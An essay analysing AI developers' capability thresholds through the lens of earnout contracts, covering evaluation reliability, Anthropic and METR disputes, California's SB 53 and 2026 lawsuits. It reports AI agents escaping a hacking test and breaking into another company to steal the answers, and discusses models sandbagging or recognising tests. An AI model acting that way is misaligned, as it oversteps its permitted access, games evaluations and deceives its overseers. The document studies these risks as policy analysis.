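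Chance is a smaller problem than incomplete elicitation, because testers can always run more attempts, but it is harder to detect that they haven't drawn out a model's full ability. AISI lets models use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on its easier hacking puzzles and up to 50 million on the harder ones, so results depend on the token budget. They also depend on how much money testers spend. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model succeeded in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy, at a median cost of $168. If AISI had stopped each attempt at $100, the same model would have failed at least half of them.

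Outside testers often have little time to find a model's best performance. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days of access for its own tests.

In the J&J case, similarly, J&J never submitted its iPlatform robot for approval, so the lack of approval was weak evidence of whether the robot would have passed. The court had to examine how J&J had treated the project. Likewise, a reviewer can learn little from a low test score without a record of how hard the testers tried.

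### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test. It might act more carefully than in ordinary use, or perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February considered whether sandbagging could distort its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that the model was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. According to an automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's disagreements with a related Anthropic report on sabotage included a concern that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

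Earnouts have a similar problem. A seller who still runs the business knows when the measuring period begins and ends, and can raise profits during it at the expense of later years. An accountant can check for this by comparing the months before and after the deadline. A tester could compare a model's test results with how it handles similar work for real users, but real users should not be using it for the most dangerous tasks, so there should be nothing to compare.

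### Tests that wear out

No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. Two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

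A perfect score can also depend on the age of the questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. By the end of that period, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the tests it used for autonomous work. A company can revise a policy quickly, as Anthropic did when it issued new versions on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Building a good replacement test takes longer, so a company that names a test in its policy needs to be building the next one already.

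The FDA's closure of the 510(k) route for J&J's robot had a similar effect because it made the contract's method of proof unavailable. The FDA announced its decision, but a benchmark becomes less useful gradually, and a developer that likes the results has little reason to disclose the decline.

### Test scores and real use

AISI's cyber ranges can overstate what a model would achieve against a real company. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

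Two evaluators can also form different impressions of the same model. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every attempt that finished. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, tested whether the model could find new flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the challenges Irregular labelled Easy, 30 percent of the Medium ones, 39 percent of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so even an experienced tester's difficulty ratings do not reliably predict how well a model will perform.

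A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in two ways, so both results matter. It can find and exploit flaws in many hardened real systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Irregular's results bear mainly on the first and AISI's on the second. Before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, though a developer looking for an excuse to do so could have cited the unsolved Elite challenges.

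In the Alexion case, Zurn held the parties to an imperfect proxy, IgG reduction, which was fair because they had chosen it together. The people at risk from a dangerous model have not agreed to a proxy, so a developer has less justification for basing a safety policy on one it knows to be poor.

Measuring real use directly is also difficult. METR had been comparing how long programmers took on tasks with and without AI, but reported in February that more of them were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without it (METR, 2026). If these were the programmers AI helped most, the trial would understate AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

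### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees when it judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

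The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 45 percent chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance at all. METR thought the sample of sixteen was too small, but more responses would not have fixed this problem. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

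The survey's wording may also have pushed the answers down. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the sixteen nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review.

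Checking only the high answers biases the result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one in five people misread the question, regardless of their answer. Rechecking the five high answers would move one down, leaving four high answers. Rechecking all sixteen would also move about two of the eleven low answers up, leaving six high answers. An earnout buyer that re-examined only the sales counting towards the target would bias its result in the same way. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

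METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion was right, but the survey's results would have been much the same if the model had been considerably more dangerous.

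METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration of research, because AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's next dispute with METR was about this kind of acceleration.

### Whether progress had doubled

From April, Anthropic's threshold depended partly on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress or would soon do so. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do, but noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

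In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

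An earnout buyer could rightly say that revenue of $1.97 million falls short of $2 million, because accountants can count revenue to the dollar. Anthropic's estimate had a wide margin of error, so a result of 1.97 could not show whether the threshold of 2 had been reached. Anthropic's public wording nevertheless implied that it had not yet been reached.

METR then looked more closely, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees between 12 August and 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table gives the results reported by Brinsa and by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most compare progress since October 2025 with progress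 over the roughly nineteen months before.

| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
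| Employees' view of their own productivity, in informal polls | About 12 times |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The last row measures something else, since a researcher who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait for computing power and may learn little from most of them. All the benchmark figures concern well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they may not carry over to more complex work.

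Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

Even a doubled pace would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the threshold compares actual progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the increase and other causes for 0.18. Progress without AI would then have run at 1.18, so actual progress would have been only about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 ÷ 1.36, or about 2.1. This assumes that AI gave no significant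 help in the earlier period, which may not be quite right. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed, which is consistent with the published figures but not established by them.

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 around a target of 2 is proportionally about as wide as an accountant's estimate that Kixeye had earned between $8 million and $22 million against a target of $15 million. Such an estimate would be of little use to Kixeye's owners.

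Readers could not narrow the range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is one of the two people who decide whether the company has met its thresholds. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

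METR published on 5 November. Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner notes. On 10 November it declared the threshold met based on expected progress, without requiring a current model to pass any test. A company with different priorities could have kept saying "not yet" on the same evidence, and an earnout buyer with $400 million at stake probably would have.

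### A clear result with a setup error

The Zero Energy test came much closer to the optimists' ideal. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but this one had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven out of eleven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended that model's twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model used as a control, failed every time.

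AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is reasonable when testing ability, but the result therefore does not describe the public versions. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start by allowing it more access than AISI had intended.

A strict protocol would probably have voided the result. If a protocol specifies the model's starting access and the model begins with more, the specified test has not taken place. Potenza's former owners lost on similar reasoning, because a trial in several cancers was not the trial their contract described. A protocol would also have to say whether GPT-6 Astra's lost attempt counts as a failure, although a score of eleven out of twelve would hardly change the conclusion.

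A more forgiving protocol would require checking whether the error changed the outcome, as the Delaware Supreme Court did with the confused invoices in *AM Buyer v. Argosy*. The answer is less certain for Zero Energy. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which suggests that they did far more than use the extra access the error gave them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures show that the error alone did not make the network easy. But the newer models might still have needed that access to succeed.

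The simplest way to check whether a capability measurement is reliable is to repeat the test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and twelve more attempts at the median cost would come to about $2,000. Nobody can rerun a company's financial year, which is why the judge in the Krafton case had to extend a deadline by 258 days. A strict rule is therefore more practical for a cyber test than for an earnout, provided that a voided result leads to a new test. If a voided result counted as "not crossed", a developer would benefit from every setup error, including its own.

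Nothing depended on the answer in this case, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI said those results supported the rating. If the result had triggered a large payment, lawyers would have spent months arguing over the setup error.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Hacking ability looks measurable in roughly the same way as a deal milestone, because breaking into a network is a definite event that testers can repeat cheaply. The pace of AI research is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without AI. The optimists may therefore be right about some thresholds and wrong about others, and several kinds of evidence would show which.

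Two evaluators could test the same models under the same written protocol, without seeing each other's results. If they nearly always agreed on whether a model had crossed a threshold, a policy could rely on the protocol much as a contract relies on an accounting schedule. Frequent disagreement would mean that the result depended on who ran the test.

Testers could help show whether elicitation was adequate by publishing how the success rate changes as they spend more. Tom Cunningham surveys ways to measure this in one of METR's July 2026 notes. If a model solves 10 percent of tasks with a budget of $100, 11 percent with $1,000 and 11 percent with $10,000, its failures are evidence that it lacks the capability. If the figures are 10, 25 and 45 percent, the testers stopped too early.

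Researchers could also look for false negatives by collecting every published finding that a model was below a threshold and checking, a year later, how many had been overturned because somebody found better prompts or tools. One reversal in fifty would compare well with ordinary audits, but ten would support the doubters. They could also check whether models did better at comparable tasks in ordinary use than in tests, which would be a sign that the models had recognised the tests.

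For AI research, outsiders need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Cunningham and Nate Rush have checked public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. Such records can't isolate one company's progress, and discoveries may become more frequent just because more people use AI. Anthropic could help by releasing the redacted figures after a delay. After a year, they would probably be of little use to a competitor, but outsiders could still use them to check whether METR had read them correctly.

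## Who could decide that a threshold is crossed, and who could enforce it

Even when a test is accurate, somebody has to decide whether the result means a model has crossed a threshold, and somebody else has to be able to challenge that decision if it is wrong. An earnout provides for both because the buyer and the seller want opposite results. The sellers have a representative who can sue for damages over a breach, and neither side can change the contract alone. A frontier safety policy has none of these features by default. The people a dangerous model might harm are not parties to the policy, and the developer can change it without their consent.

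Supporters of careful drafting think outside reviewers could decide whether a threshold has been crossed and the law could enforce it. Sceptics expect developers to choose friendly reviewers, pay any fines and rewrite thresholds that become inconvenient.

### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft each Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one exception, requiring the board and the trust to approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the risk.

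The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and oversees compliance. The equivalent in an earnout would be the buyer's finance chief writing the contract, calculating the revenue and ruling on the seller's objections.

Anthropic partly offsets this by letting many employees see the evidence. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, with reports about the officer going to a board member. The company also promises not to use employment contracts to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Auris's engineers also saw the evidence, but Fortis could take it to court on behalf of Auris's former owners.

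OpenAI also makes its decisions internally, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. The company's judgement about one model led to the first public dispute over California's AI safety law.

### What Anthropic's outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's rules for choosing external reviewers are stricter in some ways than the independence clause in the Kixeye contract. Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board about the choice and needs the trust's approval.

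The rules don't mention reviewers who hope to work for Anthropic later, although the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a report on how California could check developers' safety claims. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it in November, one of the report's writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but it shows how often people move between developers, reviewers and regulators.

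Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, so their formal review normally begins after the executives have decided. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

The reviewers' version of the report is nearly complete, because Anthropic can remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The public version can also omit trade secrets, private information and details that might endanger the public. Anthropic has to disclose each omission, and the reviewers comment on whether it was justified and whether it hides anything important to their disagreements with the company. The reviewers can't reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how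 Anthropic treated them.

These terms have two weaknesses. Since July 2026 Anthropic has been able to give different sections of its report to different reviewers, so perhaps nobody outside the company will see the whole argument. A reviewer who reads that a model is hard to steal may not know how dangerous it would be if stolen. The policy also promises reviewers the report and some answers to their questions, but not access to the models. In its June 2026 proposals for government, Anthropic recommended that evaluators also get access to a developer's most capable models. ControlByNet's former owners had a contractual right to the records behind the buyer's figure, and Anthropic's reviewers need an equivalent right.

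These reviewers' conclusions don't bind anyone, so the reviewers are not experts or arbitrators in the legal sense. They are closer to the seller in the second step of an earnout procedure, who receives the buyer's statement and has thirty days to object. If the seller's objection isn't resolved, it goes to an accountant. At Anthropic, an unresolved objection is published on a website, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can keep their original decision.

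Publicity may still influence them. METR publicly doubted Anthropic's estimate of its own progress before the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold, though nobody has shown that one caused the other. The trust can also request a review at any time, so it is the closest thing to a counterparty in Anthropic's policy. However, it can't sue, and the board must consult it before changing the policy but doesn't need its approval.

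Anthropic's June proposals also address "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient reviewer. Suppose five qualified evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of judging a borderline model to be below a threshold. A developer that could consult all five would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one favourable evaluator. If an agency assigned one at random, the chance would be 20 percent. Anthropic, which still chooses its own reviewers, suggests random assignment for high-stakes cases, along with licences for evaluators and a common fund to pay them.

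### California's law and the first dispute over it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds and safeguards. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

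The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them. It must publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days of making it. Anthropic's policy is slightly stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might find several in one release, but the total would probably still be small compared with the $400 million J&J would have owed for its first milestone.

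It's also uncertain which promises the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its statutory duties through separate documents. Williams and Freund note that these include a Frontier Compliance Framework. To enforce a threshold, an Attorney General would first have to show that it was part of the framework the law requires, much as Delaware judges have to decide which disputes a contract sends to an accountant.

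The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the company's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

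OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test and had relied on proxies and internal judgements, including the Safety Advisory Group's. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

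Unlike the Alexion contract, OpenAI's framework had no negotiating history to settle its meaning, and OpenAI published its own interpretation in the safety report released with the model. A court might have read the framework less favourably to the company, since judges sometimes interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 tells courts to interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes. But the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the Midas Project could not seek the penalty itself.

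ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. The law includes no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who works on the risk of serious incidents can report a breach to the Attorney General and sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection.

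### The other legal routes

Several other laws could give someone outside the company the power to act, but all of them leave the developer some freedom to change its thresholds first.

| Route | Who may act | On what breach | Possible penalty | Can the developer revise the threshold first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | California's Attorney General | Breaking its own framework, misleading statements, missing reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days |
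| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Yes, if it publishes the new version |
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | Failing to assess or reduce serious risks | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the legal duty remains |
| Consumer protection law, in use | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and some private plaintiffs | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Court orders and, in many states, fines | Yes, if it doesn't mislead anyone |
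| Securities law, in force | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Materially false or misleading statements | Investors' losses, fines | Yes, if it tells investors |

New York's law largely copies California's, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two important differences. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules on reporting. The office could use that power to require developers to report changes to their thresholds in more detail. Members of the public can't sue under the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

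The European law differs because its main duty comes from the act itself rather than the developer's own document. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, and those that sign it write a safety framework with their own risk levels. If a developer weakened its framework, the Commission could still find that it had breached that duty. As adopted in 2024, the act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from August 2026. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

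Investors could also make a false denial expensive. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 while wrongly denying that it has crossed a threshold, and the price falls to $90 when the truth comes out. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion, less any part of the fall that the developer could show had another cause. This liability may help explain why Anthropic updated investors so often about its AI research threshold in the autumn of 2026.

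But securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a developer tells investors that its models are dangerous and its safeguards inadequate, they have little to sue over, even if the public is in great danger.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The strongest official reactions so far have followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states wrote that the agents had carried out more than 17,000 actions and that OpenAI hadn't known about the escape. They also raised possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law.

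SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or injured. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident in the same late amendments that reduced the penalty.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, therefore had reason to look beyond that law. He had been expanding his office's AI expertise since at least February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office opened a formal investigation in August. In September it demanded more information from OpenAI, as it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued in mid-November, and *It’s the Golden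 State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the case concerns deceptive claims about safety.

Other officials have used consumer law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over the marketing of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office called the case the first of its kind by a state. Florida also wants to hold the chief executive personally liable, which no plaintiff in the earnout cases discussed so far tried to do. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

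On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). By the next day no company had responded and no court had ruled.

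Under that law, private plaintiffs generally must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which could be an early obstacle. If the plaintiffs won, the companies' own capability thresholds would hardly matter, because a court order would determine what the companies could develop.

These actions could make developers less willing to look for dangerous capabilities or admit to them. The fifteen states asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request is understandable after what happened, but OpenAI needs tests like these to find out whether a model has crossed its cyber threshold. The nonprofits rely on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus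 on how large the harm from an AI catastrophe could be. Lawyers who read that complaint may advise clients to write less candid warnings.

One earlier safety promise had an outside counterparty. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's Attorney General negotiated concessions from the company, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A policy OpenAI wrote for itself would have had no such counterparty. "Prioritise" is a loose word, but J&J's promise to treat a robot as a "priority" device cost it $600 million because a court could compare the robot with another product.

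### Should a developer be able to rewrite its own threshold?

Critics say a developer's safety commitment means little if the developer can rewrite it. The Midas Project's founder described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and follow it honestly, changing it as needed. Events at Anthropic support this criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the law, because the company published the new version and its reasons the same day.

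Those who defend amending thresholds reply that a fixed one can be wrong within a year. Tests become outdated, as AISI found with its hacking puzzles, and a developer that had to keep using them would learn nothing. AEI similarly prefers compulsory transparency to detailed rules because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise their requirements. A fixed promise would also bind only the firms careful enough to make one. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing unilaterally.

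Williams and Freund first disliked the removal of the pause commitment, then decided that honesty about a company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

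Anthropic's current policy addresses competitors more openly, but its conditions are hard to satisfy. If the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good protections and Anthropic's own are worse. Companies keep such information secret, so the evidence will usually be unclear, and Anthropic will then be free to continue. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information it needs.

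Contracts can also change. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs in October 2025 and again in April 2026, but each needed the other's agreement, so each could demand something in return for giving up a right. When a developer weakens its own threshold, nobody can refuse the change or require better safeguards elsewhere in return. Defenders of amendment are right that thresholds have to change, but that doesn't explain why the developer should be able to change them alone.

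Under SB 53, a state department will recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the computing and revenue figures that determine which developers the law covers, and the legislature will decide. The capability thresholds in each company's framework have no equivalent procedure.

### When a developer gains from denying a capability

The buyer in an earnout nearly always saves money if the milestone is missed. A developer's interests are more mixed, because an ability that requires expensive safeguards may also attract customers and investors.

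Suppose a model really has crossed a threshold. Announcing this would bring in $50 million of extra business but would cost $200 million in safeguards and delays, so the developer would save $150 million by denying it. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of somebody proving the denial false. Under SB 53, a single violation would add an expected penalty of 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, which would hardly affect the decision. A European fine of $1.2 billion would add 0.2 × $1.2 billion, or $240 million, and make honesty the cheaper choice. (This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which may matter more than any fine.)

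A developer gains most from denying that its model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards would delay a profitable release and the evidence is private. It gains from announcing the crossing when the capability impresses customers, or when a public warning might persuade governments to regulate its competitors too. Announcing may also benefit a developer that is selling shares, because an undisclosed capability could lead to a lawsuit.

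OpenAI had both incentives with GPT-5.3-Codex. Announcing the high cybersecurity level was also a way to tell customers how good the model was at programming. OpenAI还avoided the extra safeguards by denying that the model had long-range autonomy. It may have been right on both points, but a company following its commercial interests would have made the same two decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to overrule them before the release.

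Making the safeguards less burdensome would reduce the temptation to deny a capability. Anthropic did something like this when it replaced the threat of a pause with goals it already planned to pursue. Declaring its AI research threshold met in November 2026 therefore burdened the company much less than it would have under the old policy, but it also required much less of the company.

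## A capability threshold redrafted with the lessons of the cases

Suppose a safety policy says that stronger safeguards apply once "the model can substantially automate AI research". According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. A safety officer could honestly say that 26 percent is less than substantial, while a critic could cite the 90 percent figure to argue that the threshold had been met.

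The table expands the sentence into a clause with nine parts. The clause is an illustration, not any developer's text, and it uses figures that make the arithmetic easy to follow. The policy would set out the safeguards elsewhere, and a law or contract would make the clause binding.

| Part | Wording | Dispute behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A system completes at least 50 percent of the test set without human help. A system is any model the developer has trained, or any combination of such models, with its tools. | "A system" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft; "the disease" in Astellas's |
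| Test set | Version 1.0 has 600 AI research tasks that would each take an experienced researcher about a week. The reviewer keeps them secret and holds 200 more in reserve. | Kixeye's accounting schedule |
| Elicitation | The developer provides staff and tools as good as those for its main coding product, and up to $4,000 of computing per task. | J&J's "priority" devices |
| Scoring | The system crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for its score is at least 50 percent. A task with no usable result after two attempts counts as solved. | Alexion's target figures; Astellas's skipped-phase clause |
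| Decision-maker | A named reviewer runs the test, interprets these terms and publishes its decision without needing the developer's consent. It can see all test records and interview staff. An arbitrator rules on avoidance. | The accountants' limited powers in the Webata and ControlByNet cases |
| Deadline | The reviewer tests a system within 20 business days of its first use inside the company. The developer hands over the records within 5 more, and the reviewer decides within 15 days of the handover deadline. | Kixeye's 30-day limit for objections |
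| Anti-avoidance | The developer may not consider the cost of safeguards when it prepares, schedules or divides a system for testing. Its researchers record the score they expect beforehand. | Auris's ban on counting the cost of the earnout |
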